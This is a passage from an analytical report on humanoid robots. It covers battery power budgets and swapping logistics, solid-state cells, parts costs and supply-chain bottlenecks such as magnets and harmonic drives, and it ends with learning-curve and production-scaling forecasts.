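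*Stay Seated* (2026), a study of a Unitree G1 humanoid on an office-style chair, measured a battery draw of 111 W when the robot stood and 101 W when it sat. At 111 W, the G1's 421 Wh battery would last only 3.8 hours with the robot standing still. Each power figure comes from a single one-minute trial, but the small difference suggests that balancing uses little of the power and that most goes to computers, electronics and motors that are merely switched on.

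Walking uses much more power than standing. *HuMam* (2025) reports that a humanoid of about 62 kg used 35–57 W to stand and 421–673 J per metre to walk forwards, depending on the controller. Walking at 1 m/s would therefore take 421–673 W.

The following budget is illustrative, with values chosen to match Figure 03's average. The wheeled robot has the same battery, computers and arms.

| Use | Power while active | Share of time | Humanoid's average | Wheeled robot's average |
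|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, sensors and electronics | 150 W | 100% | 150 W | 150 W |
| Cooling fans | 20 W | 100% | 20 W | 20 W |
| Standing | 50 W on legs, 0 W on wheels | 60% | 30 W | 0 W |
| Moving around | 500 W on legs, 50 W on wheels | 30% | 150 W | 15 W |
| Lifting | 1,100 W | 10% | 110 W | 110 W |
| Total | | | 460 W | 295 W |

The wheeled robot runs for 2,300 ÷ 295 = 7.8 hours, almost a full shift. Wheels save energy mostly when the robot is moving around, so they would save little for one that stands at a bench all day. A wheeled base can also hold a larger battery near the floor, where the weight makes the robot more stable. Wheels on the ends of legs save less because the motors still have to hold the knees bent, as *X2-N* notes about its own robot.

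Better software also saves energy. In *ECO* (2026), a small humanoid used about a sixth as much motor power to walk under a learned policy as under a controller based on a physics model. Battery life would increase by a smaller factor, because the computer would still draw the same power. *ToddlerBot* (2025) allows 15 W for the computer and camera of another small humanoid. If ECO's robot used that much too, cutting its motor power from 15 W to 2.5 W would reduce the total from 30 W to 17.5 W and let the robot run about 70% longer.

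### Short bursts of power

A battery must also supply peak power when many joints work at once. If its voltage drops too far, the computers can shut down, and the failure may look like a software crash. Cells that deliver high power generally store less energy per kilogram, so designing for peak power shortens the running time.

Taylor (2026), in *Robot Joints, Lunar Nights, and the Fine Print*, describes two ways to wire 56 cells for a peak of 3 kW. With four parallel rows of 14 cells in series, the pack supplies about 60 A at 50 V. With two parallel rows of 28, it supplies 30 A at 100 V, which cuts the heat lost in the same cables to a quarter. But each cell still delivers 15 A, so the pack's voltage drops by the same percentage under load in both layouts. An engineer can measure this drop by logging the voltage during the heaviest lift, with the battery nearly empty.

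### Why a bigger battery helps less each time

A larger battery adds weight, and the robot needs more power to carry it. Suppose a humanoid weighs 50 kg without its battery, and the battery stores 200 Wh/kg. Computing and cooling take 170 W regardless of the robot's weight, and the other 290 W in the budget rises in proportion to total mass.

| Battery mass | Capacity | Average power | Running time |
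|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 kg | 2.3 kWh | 460 W | 5.0 h |
| 23 kg | 4.6 kWh | 514 W | 8.9 h |
| 46 kg | 9.2 kWh | 623 W | 14.8 h |

Doubling the battery's size adds 79% to the running time, and doubling it again adds 65%. However large the battery, the robot could not run for more than about 42 hours.

This calculation overstates the benefit of big batteries. Heat in the leg motors rises with the square of the torque, so the 96 kg robot in the last row would produce about 2.4 times as much heat in its legs as the 61.5 kg one. The heavier robot would also fall harder. GlobalSpec's *Humanoid robots are tripping over their high energy demands* explains that space often limits battery size before weight does, because a human-sized torso has little room and the pack must not upset the robot's balance. Figure saves some space and weight by making the battery's casing part of the torso's structure.

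### How fast batteries are improving

*Battery Energy Density in 2026* (2025) gives these ranges. A pack stores less energy per kilogram than its cells because its casing, wiring, electronics and cooling add weight.

| Type | Cells | Whole packs | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium iron phosphate | 160–210 Wh/kg | 125–180 Wh/kg | Cheaper cars, grid storage |
| High-nickel lithium-ion | 240–300 Wh/kg | 160–220 Wh/kg | Long-range cars |
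| Silicon-dominant lithium-ion | 350–450 Wh/kg | 250–350 Wh/kg | Drones, defence, aviation |

IEA's *Ultra-fast charging batteries* (2026) reports that the average electric-car pack stores about 60% more energy per kilogram than it did a decade ago. At that rate, 4.8% a year, a robot that runs for four hours today would take about 15 years to reach eight hours with a battery of the same weight. Progress could be slower for the best cells, since IDTechEx's *China Pushes Ahead in Battery Technology Race* (2025) finds that the energy density of nickel-based car cells has plateaued.

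Figure improved faster, raising its packs' energy density by 94% over three generations. But its first robot carried bulky rectangular modules in a backpack, so much of the gain probably came from better packaging, which a company can't repeat indefinitely.

Silicon-dominant cells could lengthen running times sooner, but they are expensive and tend to wear out faster. If a pack lasted 300 charges, a robot that charged it three times a day would need a new one after 100 days.

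### What solid-state cells have delivered

Solid-state cells have a solid instead of a liquid between their electrodes, which can make them lighter and less likely to catch fire. By late 2026, they had reached humanoids only as samples and in small batches.

The Chinese carmaker XPENG announced in October that it had completed small-scale production of a solid-state battery for its IRON humanoid. Gasgoo's *XPENG Starts Small-Scale Production of Solid-State Battery for Humanoid Robots* (2026) quotes the company as saying the battery weighs about 30% less than a conventional one and has roughly 30% more capacity. If both figures describe the same pack, it stores 1.3 ÷ 0.7 = 1.86 times as much energy per kilogram. But the extra capacity would extend a four-hour running time to only a little over five hours. XPENG plans to deliver the robots from 2027, initially to guide visitors and demonstrate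 products, tasks that put little load on a battery.

Samsung SDI began supplying samples of solid-state battery cells for humanoid robots in September and aims to mass-produce the cells in the second half of 2027, according to *삼성SDI "휴머노이드용 전고체 배터리, 내년 하반기 양산 목표"* (황, 2026). Customers are still testing the samples.

Cars need far more cells than robots, and their makers are cautious. Popa (2026), in *China wants solid-state batteries in use by 2030*, reports that in June the chairman of CATL, China's largest battery maker, rated the technology four out of nine, where nine means ready for vehicle production. Robots might adopt solid-state batteries before cars do because they need only small packs and can bear a higher price per kilowatt-hour.

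### Keeping Atlas working all day

Boston Dynamics' *atlas spec sheet* (2026) lists a battery life of four hours for the production Atlas, or two with heavy lifting. The robot walks to a station and changes its own battery in about three minutes, and the used battery takes 1.5 hours to charge. The sheet doesn't list the battery's capacity, but if it charges in that time from a 15 A, 110 V outlet, which supplies at most 1.65 kW, it holds no more than about 2.5 kWh. Over four hours of typical use, the robot would then average at most about 620 W.

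One Atlas needs two packs and one charger to work around the clock, because the spare is ready long before the robot needs it. For a fleet that spreads its swaps evenly:

- chargers = robots × charging time ÷ (running time + swap time), rounded up
- packs = robots + chargers

| | Typical work | Heavy lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Running time per pack | 4 h | 2 h |
| Swaps per robot per day | 5.9 | 11.7 |
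| Time lost to swaps per day | 18 min | 35 min |
| Equipment for one robot | 2 packs, 1 charger | 2 packs, 1 charger |
| Equipment for ten robots | 14 packs, 4 chargers | 18 packs, 8 chargers |

The time lost excludes the walk to the station. If all ten robots started work with full batteries at the same time, they would need ten spare packs instead of four, so a factory should stagger the first swaps. It should also keep a few extra packs in case a charger fails.

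### Other ways to avoid stopping

**Charging in the robot.** If Atlas had to wait 1.5 hours for its battery to charge, it would work 17.5 hours a day. Figure 03 charges at up to 2 kW. If it held that rate, its battery would fill in about 70 minutes and it could work up to 19.5 hours a day. However, batteries usually charge more slowly as they fill, and fast charging can shorten their life.

Notebookcheck reports that Figure 03 charges through coils in its feet when it steps onto a mat. If the robot can work while it charges, it needs to spend only 23% of its time on the mat (460 ÷ 2,000), or about 14 minutes per hour. A mat in front of its main workstation might remove the need for breaks to charge.

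A robot that works in one place can run on mains power through a cable, which removes the battery's limit on working hours. But a job done in one place rarely needs legs, so a fixed arm would usually be cheaper.

**Spare robots.** If each robot works 73% of the time, eight continuous jobs require 11 robots. At $50,000 each, the three extra robots cost $150,000. With battery swapping, eight robots need only three spare packs and three chargers, but spare robots can also cover for breakdowns.

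### Wear and cost per hour

Batteries lose capacity with each charge. Suppose a pack lasts 1,000 full charges. If two packs keep one Atlas working around the clock, each needs about three charges a day and lasts about 11 months, or less than six months with constant heavy lifting. Popa reports that China's battery plan for 2026–2030 includes a target of lithium cells that last 15,000 charges. At three charges a day, those cells would last almost 14 years, probably longer than the robot.

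Prices for robot packs are hard to find, but vehicle pack prices give a lower bound. *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* (Kothari) reports BloombergNEF's 2026 averages of $104 per kWh for electric cars and $207 for buses and commercial vehicles outside China. Robot makers probably pay more because they order custom packs in small numbers, which *EV batteries cannot simply power humanoid robots* (Huang, 2026) also identifies as a problem. Figure designed its first production line to make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. Their batteries would hold 27.6 MWh in total, as much as 460 cars with 60 kWh packs.

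At the car price, a 2.3 kWh pack costs about $240, or 5 cents per working hour if it lasts 1,000 charges of five hours each. At $1,000 per kWh, the hourly cost is 46 cents, or 92 cents if hard work halves the running time. Electricity at 15 cents per kWh adds about 7 cents an hour. The $16,000 hand in the earlier example costs 5.3 cents per grasp, or about $21 an hour at 400 grasps an hour, so a longer-lived hand would save far more on such a robot than a cheaper battery would.

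Swapping also makes cheaper cells more practical. Iron phosphate packs cost over 40% less per kWh than nickel-based ones in 2025, according to the IEA, though part of that gap reflects the use of iron phosphate in stationary storage. They store about 20% less energy for their weight, based on the middle of each pack range in the density table. An Atlas with an iron phosphate battery of the same weight might run for 3.2 hours instead of four, which still leaves plenty of time to charge the spare.

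### Where batteries limit the work

Warehouse and factory robots are rarely far from an outlet, so short running times mainly add the cost of spare battery packs, chargers and floor space. If four hours is too short for a company to use humanoids at one of these sites, it can solve the problem with equipment already on sale.

A household robot may do only two or three hours of chores a day, which a five-hour battery covers easily. Finding room for a charging mat or station in a small flat is harder. Without one, someone has to remember to plug the robot in, and if they forget, it can't work the next day.

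Batteries limit robots most in remote and heavy outdoor work. A robot that runs for two hours under heavy loads needs four packs for an eight-hour day away from any power supply. If each weighs 12 kg, someone has to bring 36 kg of spares to the site and charge all four packs overnight. Atlas can operate at −20 °C, but a battery that delivers 25% less energy in such cold would cut its runtime from two hours to 90 minutes, and the same day's work would take six packs. A vehicle with a generator could recharge them on site, but a search team on a mountain or in a collapsed building may be unable to bring one close enough.

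## What robots cost to build and where the parts come from

Most of the money spent on building a humanoid goes into the joints, so a cheaper battery would do little to lower its price. Estimates of the joints' share range from about 30% to 70% of the cost of parts. Much of that disagreement arises because the estimates cover different robots and count the hands differently.

### What a humanoid costs to make

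The firmest figures come from Unitree, which has to report its costs to a stock exchange. According to its May 2026 prospectus, the company sold 5,215 humanoids in 2025 at an average price of 166,400 yuan. Dividing production costs by the number sold gives about 61,300 yuan ($8,900) per robot. Across all of Unitree's products, materials accounted for 82% of production costs, factory overheads for 10% and direct labour for 8%, so moving assembly to a country with lower wages would save little.

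Mechanical parts made up 51% of Unitree's purchases, electronic parts 22%, and electrical items such as wiring and batteries another 22%. The company's prospectus does not split the cost by component. Unitree builds its own motors and gearboxes, so the cost of a joint is probably spread over all three categories.

*China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026) estimates that the parts of a Unitree G1 cost $8,976, based on the robot's design and inquiries to suppliers about prices. This is up to a quarter more than the roughly $7,300 implied by Unitree's prospectus if materials make up 82% of the cost of a humanoid too. The gap may be smaller, because Unitree says materials are a larger share of cost for humanoids than for its other products. The prospectus figure is also an average across several models, while the paper's estimate is for the G1 alone.

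McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* gives each component group's typical share of the total parts cost. The right-hand column shows those shares in dollars for a robot with $9,000 of parts.

| Parts | Share of parts cost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | $3,600–5,400 |
| Sensors | 10–20% | $900–1,800 |
| Computing and control | 10–15% | $900–1,350 |
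| Structure | 5–10% | $450–900 |
| Battery | 5–10% | $450–900 |
| Everything else, such as cooling and wiring | 10–15% | $900–1,350 |

Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026) also puts actuators at 40–60% of build cost and counts 28 to 44 of them per robot. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the share at 50–70%. *BOM Costs*, a page by the robot maker Humanoid, cites estimates from the research firm Interact Analysis of over 50% for simple humanoids and a little over 30% for elaborate ones.

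Hands could explain most of that range. The basic G1 has no working fingers. A pair of Unitree's Dex5-S hands sells for about $13,000, which is more than the parts for the rest of the robot cost. Unitree's gross margin on components is 59%, so the pair might cost about $5,300 to make. Adding them would bring the total to about $14,300, and the same body actuators would then account for 31–44% of the cost instead of 50–70%. Comparing two breakdowns therefore requires knowing whether each counts the finger motors under hands or actuators.

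### Cost per working hour

A buyer cares less about the cost of parts than about the cost of an hour's work:

cost per working hour = (price ÷ years of life + yearly service) ÷ working hours per year + operator's wage ÷ utilisation

Knuhtsen and colleagues calculate that a teleoperated G1 carrying plastic bins costs less than the $30 an hour they assume for a worker. They assume a price of $27,300, a two-year life with no resale value, two shifts a day and a yearly service contract at 15% of the price. The G1 works for 10–15 minutes and then cools for 5–10, which they treat as working for 50–67% of a shift.

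The example below uses those figures and assumes that the robot works 2,400 of 4,000 scheduled hours a year, a utilisation of 60%. It also assumes that an operator earns $10 an hour and waits while the robot cools. Electricity adds only a few cents.

| Case | Robot | Operator | Total per working hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $7.39 | $16.67 | $24.06 |
| Half the price | $3.70 | $16.67 | $20.36 |
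| Four-year life | $4.55 | $16.67 | $21.22 |
| 90% utilisation | $4.93 | $11.11 | $16.04 |
| One operator for four robots | $7.39 | $4.17 | $11.56 |
| A $13,000 pair of hands every year | $12.81 | $16.67 | $29.48 |
| A $50,000 robot | $13.54 | $16.67 | $30.21 |

In this example, software that let one person supervise four robots would save more than three times as much as halving the robot's price. A robot that needed no operator would cost $7.39 an hour. If the operator's wage were $20 an hour, the basic case would come to about $41.

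Overheating limits how long a robot can work, which makes its hourly cost higher than the purchase price suggests. The first Unitree G1s could hold 2–3 kg with bent arms for two or three minutes, then needed about half an hour to cool. At that rate, the robot alone would cost about $58 per working hour. Current G1s carry 5 kg for 10–15 minutes. Knuhtsen and colleagues attribute the improvement to smoother magnetic forces, more tightly packed copper windings and fans around the pelvis, though they had no access to Unitree's endurance tests. On these assumptions, better motors and cooling cut the robot's hourly cost by almost a factor of eight at the same purchase price.

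### Parts that are hard to make in quantity

A robot company can buy more computers or sheet metal at short notice, but five kinds of part are harder to get quickly. Finger motors are the most numerous of the five.

Many of the smallest finger motors are coreless. In an ordinary motor, the coils are wound on iron. In a coreless one, the coil is a thin cup of copper wire, bonded with resin, that turns around a fixed magnet. Without the iron, the rotor is light and turns smoothly. But the wire can be as fine as a hair, and the cup must keep its shape while it spins through a narrow gap, so makers need special winding machines and have to test each motor. Pei lists the cost of 16–20 small motors as a main limitation of hands that have one at each joint. According to patent analyses that Pei cites, Optimus has 25 actuators in each forearm, or 50 per robot. If 1% of them were faulty but passed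 inspection, about 40% of the robots would ship with at least one bad actuator. Tesla's eventual target of 20,000 robots a week would require a million of these actuators a week.

Planetary roller screws are slow to make because the threads on the screw, nut and rollers must match to within a few micrometres for the parts to share the load. A manufacturer cuts the parts, hardens the steel, which distorts it slightly, and then grinds the threads to their final shape. The inside of the nut is the most difficult part to grind because the wheel has to fit inside it. Few companies build thread grinders that are accurate enough, and their customers need time to learn to use them. If each screw took two hours to grind and a machine ran for 6,000 hours a year, it would produce 3,000 screws, enough for 214 robots with 14 each. Building 100,000 such robots a year would take about 470 machines.

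Harmonic drives depend on a steel cup that has to flex on every turn without cracking. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a manufacturing process of about 13 steps, including hours of heat treatment and gear cutting to within micrometres. The Japanese supplier Harmonic Drive took decades to perfect it. Its Chinese rival Leaderdrive has worked on it for more than 20 years, but Knuhtsen and colleagues report that many people still consider Leaderdrive's drives less reliable.

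Even so, Leaderdrive's accounts show little sign of an acute shortage. 绿的谐波 (2026), the company's reply to questions from the Shanghai exchange, reports revenue of 571 million yuan in 2025, up 47%. The company's gross margin fell from about 37.5% to 36.9%, and the advance payments it held from customers fell by 71%. Buyers competing for scarce drives would probably accept higher prices and pay early to reserve supplies. Leaderdrive is only one supplier, and its payment terms may have changed, but the figures suggest it could expand about as fast as its customers wanted.

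Force sensors for wrists and ankles usually have a metal body with thin beams that bend slightly under load. Strain gauges bonded to the beams change resistance as they bend. Bonding the gauges carefully takes work, and so does calibrating the sensor. A six-axis sensor measures force in three directions and twist about three axes, but each load affects several gauges, so the maker applies known loads to every sensor and calculates a 6 × 6 table of correction factors for it. If calibration takes half an hour and a robot has four sensors, a factory that makes 1,000 robots a week needs about 12 test rigs running day and night.

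Designers can avoid some of these parts. Unitree's low-geared joints use planetary gears, which many factories can cut on ordinary machines. Knuhtsen and colleagues say these joints are up to 80% cheaper than ones with harmonic drives. A shortage of harmonic drives would therefore limit some humanoids much more than others. Low gearing also reduces the need for force sensors, but almost every compact electric motor still needs strong magnets.

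### Magnets and export licences

The strongest permanent magnets consist mostly of neodymium, iron and boron. Manufacturers mill the alloy into a fine powder, press it in a magnetic field to align the grains, and bake it into a solid block. They often add dysprosium or terbium to keep the magnet strong when the motor is hot. These elements occur mixed with chemically similar ones, and a refinery needs hundreds of separation stages to isolate them. China makes roughly 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets and refines most of the materials, so a magnet factory elsewhere may still depend on Chinese supplies.

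Magnets make up a small share of a robot's cost. Two kilograms at $100 per kilogram would be about 2% of $9,000 in parts. But a motor designed around them does not work without them, and a weaker kind of magnet would require a larger motor, which would not fit in a hand or forearm.

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Musk told investors that month that the rule had affected Optimus. He said Tesla had used permanent magnets in the robot's arms to save space, though it could design larger motors without them. China wanted an assurance that the magnets would have no military use.

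China announced wider controls in October 2025, then suspended them until 10 November 2026 after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. The suspension left the April licensing rules in place. Magnet orders placed after that date could face the wider controls unless China extends the suspension, and buyers will need to allow time for a licence in any case. By the autumn of 2026, Tesla and reporters were naming hands, custom gears and suppliers' quality as the problems with Optimus. Magnets were probably no longer its main constraint, although a refused licence could make them so again.

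### Chinese and Western suppliers

China's advantage extends well beyond magnets. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that components there cost 20–40% less than Western equivalents. On that basis, the G1's $8,976 of parts would cost about $11,200–15,000 in the West. The gap is wider for some parts, such as Unitree's own motors, which can cost as little as 30–40% of the price of comparable Western ones. A Leaderdrive gearbox sometimes costs a third as much as one from Harmonic Drive.

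Robot makers in China benefit from suppliers that developed to serve other industries. The country assembled 31.3 million vehicles in 2024 and has more than 3,000 suppliers of drone parts. Many of the motors, batteries and position sensors those suppliers make also suit robots. Unitree depends on outside suppliers more than its reputation suggests. According to its prospectus, its production machinery was worth only 13 million yuan when new, while its purchases in 2025 came to 794 million yuan, so other firms own much of the capacity to make its parts. Its five largest suppliers provided less than a quarter of those purchases, which makes it easier to replace one that fails.

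Being close to suppliers also speeds up design. A Chinese supplier can deliver samples of some parts on the same or the next day, and Unitree can produce a sample of a redesigned joint within weeks. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that a Western company may need more than three months to get a custom motor and gearbox. Over a year, a company in China could make perhaps ten attempts, compared with four for a Western one. Several American start-ups run their hardware teams in China for this reason, and Tesla buys parts there for Optimus.

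A cheaper part can cost more per hour of use if it wears out sooner. If each gearbox replacement also costs $300 in labour and lost work, a $600 gearbox that lasts 10,000 hours costs 9 cents an hour, while a $200 one that lasts 5,000 hours costs 10 cents. The $200 gearbox is still the obvious choice for a research robot that runs for 500 hours a year, because it would last ten years.

### The learning curve

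Manufacturers get better at making a product as they make more of it. In many industries, cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output, the total number ever made, doubles. If that percentage is r, written as a fraction, then after d doublings

cost = starting cost × (1 − r)^d.

If cost falls 20% with each doubling of total output, an 80% cut takes 7.2 doublings (0.8^d = 0.2, so d = ln 0.2 ÷ ln 0.8 = 7.2). Total output then has to reach 2^7.2, or about 150 times its starting level. A small change in the 20% rate changes this multiple a lot.

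| Product | Fall per doubling | Doublings for an 80% cut | Total output needed, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion cells | about 20% | 7.2 | 150 |
| Unitree's quadrupeds, 2023–2025 | about 17% | 8.6 | 400 |
| Ford Model T, 1909–1923 | about 15% | 9.9 | 960 |
| Unitree's humanoids, 2024–2025 | about 7% | 22 | nearly 5 million |

The car and battery figures are for prices, while the Unitree figures are rough calculations from production costs and sales in its prospectus. The Unitree figures leave out quadrupeds sold before 2022. If Unitree sold 3,000 of those, the quadrupeds' rate would be about 20%. Changes in the mix of models also affect both rates. Industrial robots would be a closer comparison than cars, but their rate is hard to measure because average prices combine small and large arms, and newer models are faster and more accurate.

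The humanoids' low rate of cost decline probably comes from counting robots instead of actuators. Unitree had sold 417 humanoids by the end of 2024 and 5,632 by the end of 2025, which is almost four doublings. But its engineers had already learned to make similar joints for quadrupeds. At 12 actuators per quadruped and 28 per humanoid, the company's total output of actuators doubled less than twice in 2025. The cost of a humanoid fell by about 14% with each doubling of actuator output. A forecaster who starts the count at the first humanoid will expect costs to fall too fast, because humanoid output starts from a low base and doubles more quickly than output of familiar parts.

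Prices can also fall for reasons other than learning. Unitree's average humanoid price dropped by 94,000 yuan between 2024 and 2025, but its average cost fell by only 18,800 yuan. The other four-fifths of the price cut came out of the company's gross profit on each robot. Unitree's margin on humanoids was still 63%, so it can cut prices further in this way, but not indefinitely.

### Whether machines can get cheaper as chips did

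In a May 2025 essay that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, Brooks argues that machines that move real loads cannot become exponentially cheaper the way computers did. A motor that has to lift 10 kg cannot shrink like a transistor, which can still represent a 0 or a 1 at a smaller size. Brooks allows that today's machines may be about four times as large as they need to be, so they might eventually cost a quarter as much.

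Unitree's cheapest quadruped cost $45,000 in 2018, and by 2026 its entry-level model started at $1,600–2,800, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The price fell by a factor of at least 16, but this exaggerates the progress because the two robots differ in size and purpose, and the first was a research machine made in small numbers. Still, the savings came largely from simpler parts, larger volumes and in-house production, none of which requires a smaller robot.

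Brooks's argument sets a limit on size, but size explains little of what a robot costs today. The G1 weighs about 35 kg, so its parts cost roughly $256 per kilogram. BYD's Seagull, an electric car that weighs more than a tonne, sells for under $8,000 in China, less than the G1's parts cost. The robot is expensive because it requires precise work on many small parts that suppliers make in modest numbers. Such costs usually fall as manufacturers gain experience.

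Raw materials will limit savings more as a robot's other costs fall. Suppose copper, steel, magnets and battery materials make up 10% of a robot's cost and their prices stay the same, while the rest of the cost falls by 20% each time total output doubles. An 80% cut in the robot's cost would then take 9.8 doublings, compared with 7.2 if the whole cost fell at that rate, and total output would have to grow about 920-fold instead of 150-fold. If these materials made up 20% of the cost, it could never fall by the full 80%, however many robots were built.

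Computing is the part most likely to get cheaper the way chips did, but it makes up only 10–15% of the parts cost, so a humanoid would still be expensive even if its computers were free. Gearboxes, screws and force sensors fit the learning curve better, because most of their cost is in machining, bonding and testing. Brooks's view fits magnets, copper and battery cells best, because the amount a robot needs depends on the force and energy its job requires.

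Both views fit hands, whose motors can hardly shrink further but whose prices have already fallen sharply.

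## From prototype to millions of robots: lead times and forecasts

Robots get cheaper as companies make more of them, but a company cannot make more until it has finished the design, lined up suppliers and opened a factory. Each of these stages takes months or years. Forecasters who expect half a million humanoids a year by 2030 and those who expect many millions disagree mainly about how much these stages can be shortened.

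### The stages from design to volume

AgiBot, the Chinese company that shipped the most humanoids in the first half of 2026, had built 20,000 by September. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), the company describes three "entirely separate challenges": building a prototype, designing a product for mass production, and setting up supply chains, quality control and maintenance.

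| Stage | Duration | What can run alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Weeks per redesigned joint in China, often over three months in the West | Factory planning |
| Life testing | About 12 days per million cycles, plus redesigns | Tooling for parts that have passed |
| Tooling, such as moulds and fixtures | 6 months (assumed) | Factory construction |
| Supplier capacity | More than a year | Tooling and factory construction |
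| Factory | 6–12 months in China, 2 years or more in the West | Tooling and supplier expansion |
| Ramp-up | About a year | First deployments |
| Deployment | Months for one site, years for thousands | Ramp-up |

The factory times come from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Ford converted a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in 8–10 months, so a Western company can save more than a year by refitting an old car factory. Denain and Rivière expect parts shortages to ease only after about the first year of an expansion.

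The ramp-up figure is based on Tesla's plan, which allows about a year from the start of Optimus production in October 2026 to making a useful robot at scale. Deployment at one site can be quick. The Chinese company Galbot launched a two-armed wheeled robot in January 2026 and announced in March that the robot had passed acceptance on a production line at the battery maker CATL, according to Yang (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*.

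Spreading to thousands of sites is slower, even for simple machines. In a debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls writing six years earlier that Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels, seemed about to appear everywhere (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that engineering work, maintenance and thin profit margins have slowed their spread.

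Suppose a Chinese company has a working prototype. It needs 7 months for life tests and redesigns, 6 for tooling, 18 for its suppliers to expand, 9 to build a factory and 12 to ramp up production. Done one after another, these stages take 52 months. If tooling, supplier expansion and construction all begin when the tests end, only the longest of the three adds to the total, which falls to 7 + 18 + 12 = 37 months. Building the factory faster would then save no time, while halving the suppliers' time would save 9 months.

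The company could also order tools and parts before the tests end. That might save the first seven months, but if the tests then expose a weak finger joint, it would have to scrap moulds and renegotiate orders. Tesla took a similar risk when it started production with the Optimus hand still unfinished.

### How many robots a software advance can reach

A software update skips most of these stages, but its benefit depends on how many capable robots are already at work.

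There is no exact count of humanoid robots. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts for the first half of 2026: 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports a fourth count, nearly 25,000, from IDC. The trackers may differ on which machines qualify as humanoids and whether to include robots that makers keep for themselves.

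Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports the latest figures, which come from Counterpoint Research: more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 since January. Adding the 2025 installations from Counterpoint's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives about 54,000 humanoids in 21 months.

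Few of these robots do industrial work. In the first half of 2026, entertainment, research, education and data collection accounted for more than 60% of shipments, and guiding visitors or shoppers for about 19%, as Yang reports from Counterpoint's data. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Counterpoint had forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of installations in 2027. The number of robots is growing at least as fast as Counterpoint expected, but their uses would have to change very quickly to match that forecast.

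MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, quotes an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". If a software update made all 54,000 robots as efficient as humans, the gain would equal the work of 27,000 people on each shift. The real gain would be smaller. Unitree shipped more than 7,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, mostly G1s, and the basic G1 has no working fingers for better software to control.

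Industrial robots are a much larger target for new software than humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted 5 million in use in 2025 and more than 600,000 installed that year. If new software let 5% of them do useful extra work, it would reach 250,000 machines, nearly five times the number of humanoids. But most industrial robots in Chinese factories are fixed machines built for a single purpose, according to MERICS, and many would need cameras or different grippers first.

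### Targets and outcomes

Western humanoid companies have missed their production targets by wide margins. In March 2025 Musk told employees that Tesla hoped to make about 5,000 Optimus robots that year and ten times as many in 2026. The table's 2025 outcomes for Tesla and Figure are estimates by the research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune (2026).

| Company | Target or planned capacity | Outcome |
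|---|---|---|
| Tesla | About 5,000 in 2025 | A few hundred or fewer shipped |
| Tesla | About 50,000 in 2026 | Several hundred a week by August |
| Figure | A first line able to make up to 12,000 a year | A few hundred or fewer shipped in 2025 |
| Agility | 10,000 a year from its Oregon factory | About 150–500 a year |
| UBTech | 5,000 of its industrial model in 2026, raised from 2,000–3,000 | About 1,000 humanoids in the first half |

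Tesla keeps most of its robots, so shipments may understate how many it built. Even so, 500 robots a week for all of 2026 would total only 26,000, about half the target. Agility may have fallen short because it lacked orders rather than because it had trouble building robots.

Forecasts for Chinese makers have more often been too low. Morgan Stanley expected China's humanoid sales to reach about 28,000 in 2026, according to Fortune's June article. By the end of September, Counterpoint Research had counted 38,000 shipments worldwide, nearly all from Chinese companies, although the two firms may count differently. Counterpoint's *global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent yoy in h1 2026* (2026) projected more than 50,000 for the year, and reaching 50,000 now requires only 12,000 more in the last quarter.

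The two records are compatible because small robots that dance, greet visitors or serve in laboratories can sell without skilled or durable hands, while Tesla has been trying to build a robot that needs hands with both qualities. Forecasters should therefore be cautious about applying the growth rate of these small robots to robots like Tesla's.

### The doubling calculation

The number of doublings needed to grow from a to b is log₂(b ÷ a). Growing from 20,000 robots a year to 1 billion takes log₂(50,000), or about 15.6, doublings. That would take about 16 years at one doubling a year and 8 years at two. The doubling times below for existing robots are Denain and Rivière's estimates for 2022–2025.

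| Growth rate | Doubling time | Years from 20,000 to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 6 months | 8 |
| Quadrupeds | 10 months | 13 |
| One doubling a year | 12 months | 16 |
| 30% a year | 32 months | 41 |
| Robotic arms | 98 months | 127 |

The starting point matters much less than the growth rate. Humanoid makers shipped about 16,000 robots in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about 64,000. Starting from that rate instead of 20,000 a year means only 1.7 fewer doublings to reach the same output.

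Annual output also differs from the number of robots in existence. If output doubles every year, each year's production roughly equals all earlier production combined, so the total number of robots reaches 1 billion about a year before annual output does. Wear matters more once growth slows. Keeping 1 billion robots at work takes 500 million new ones a year if each lasts two years, but 100 million if each lasts ten.

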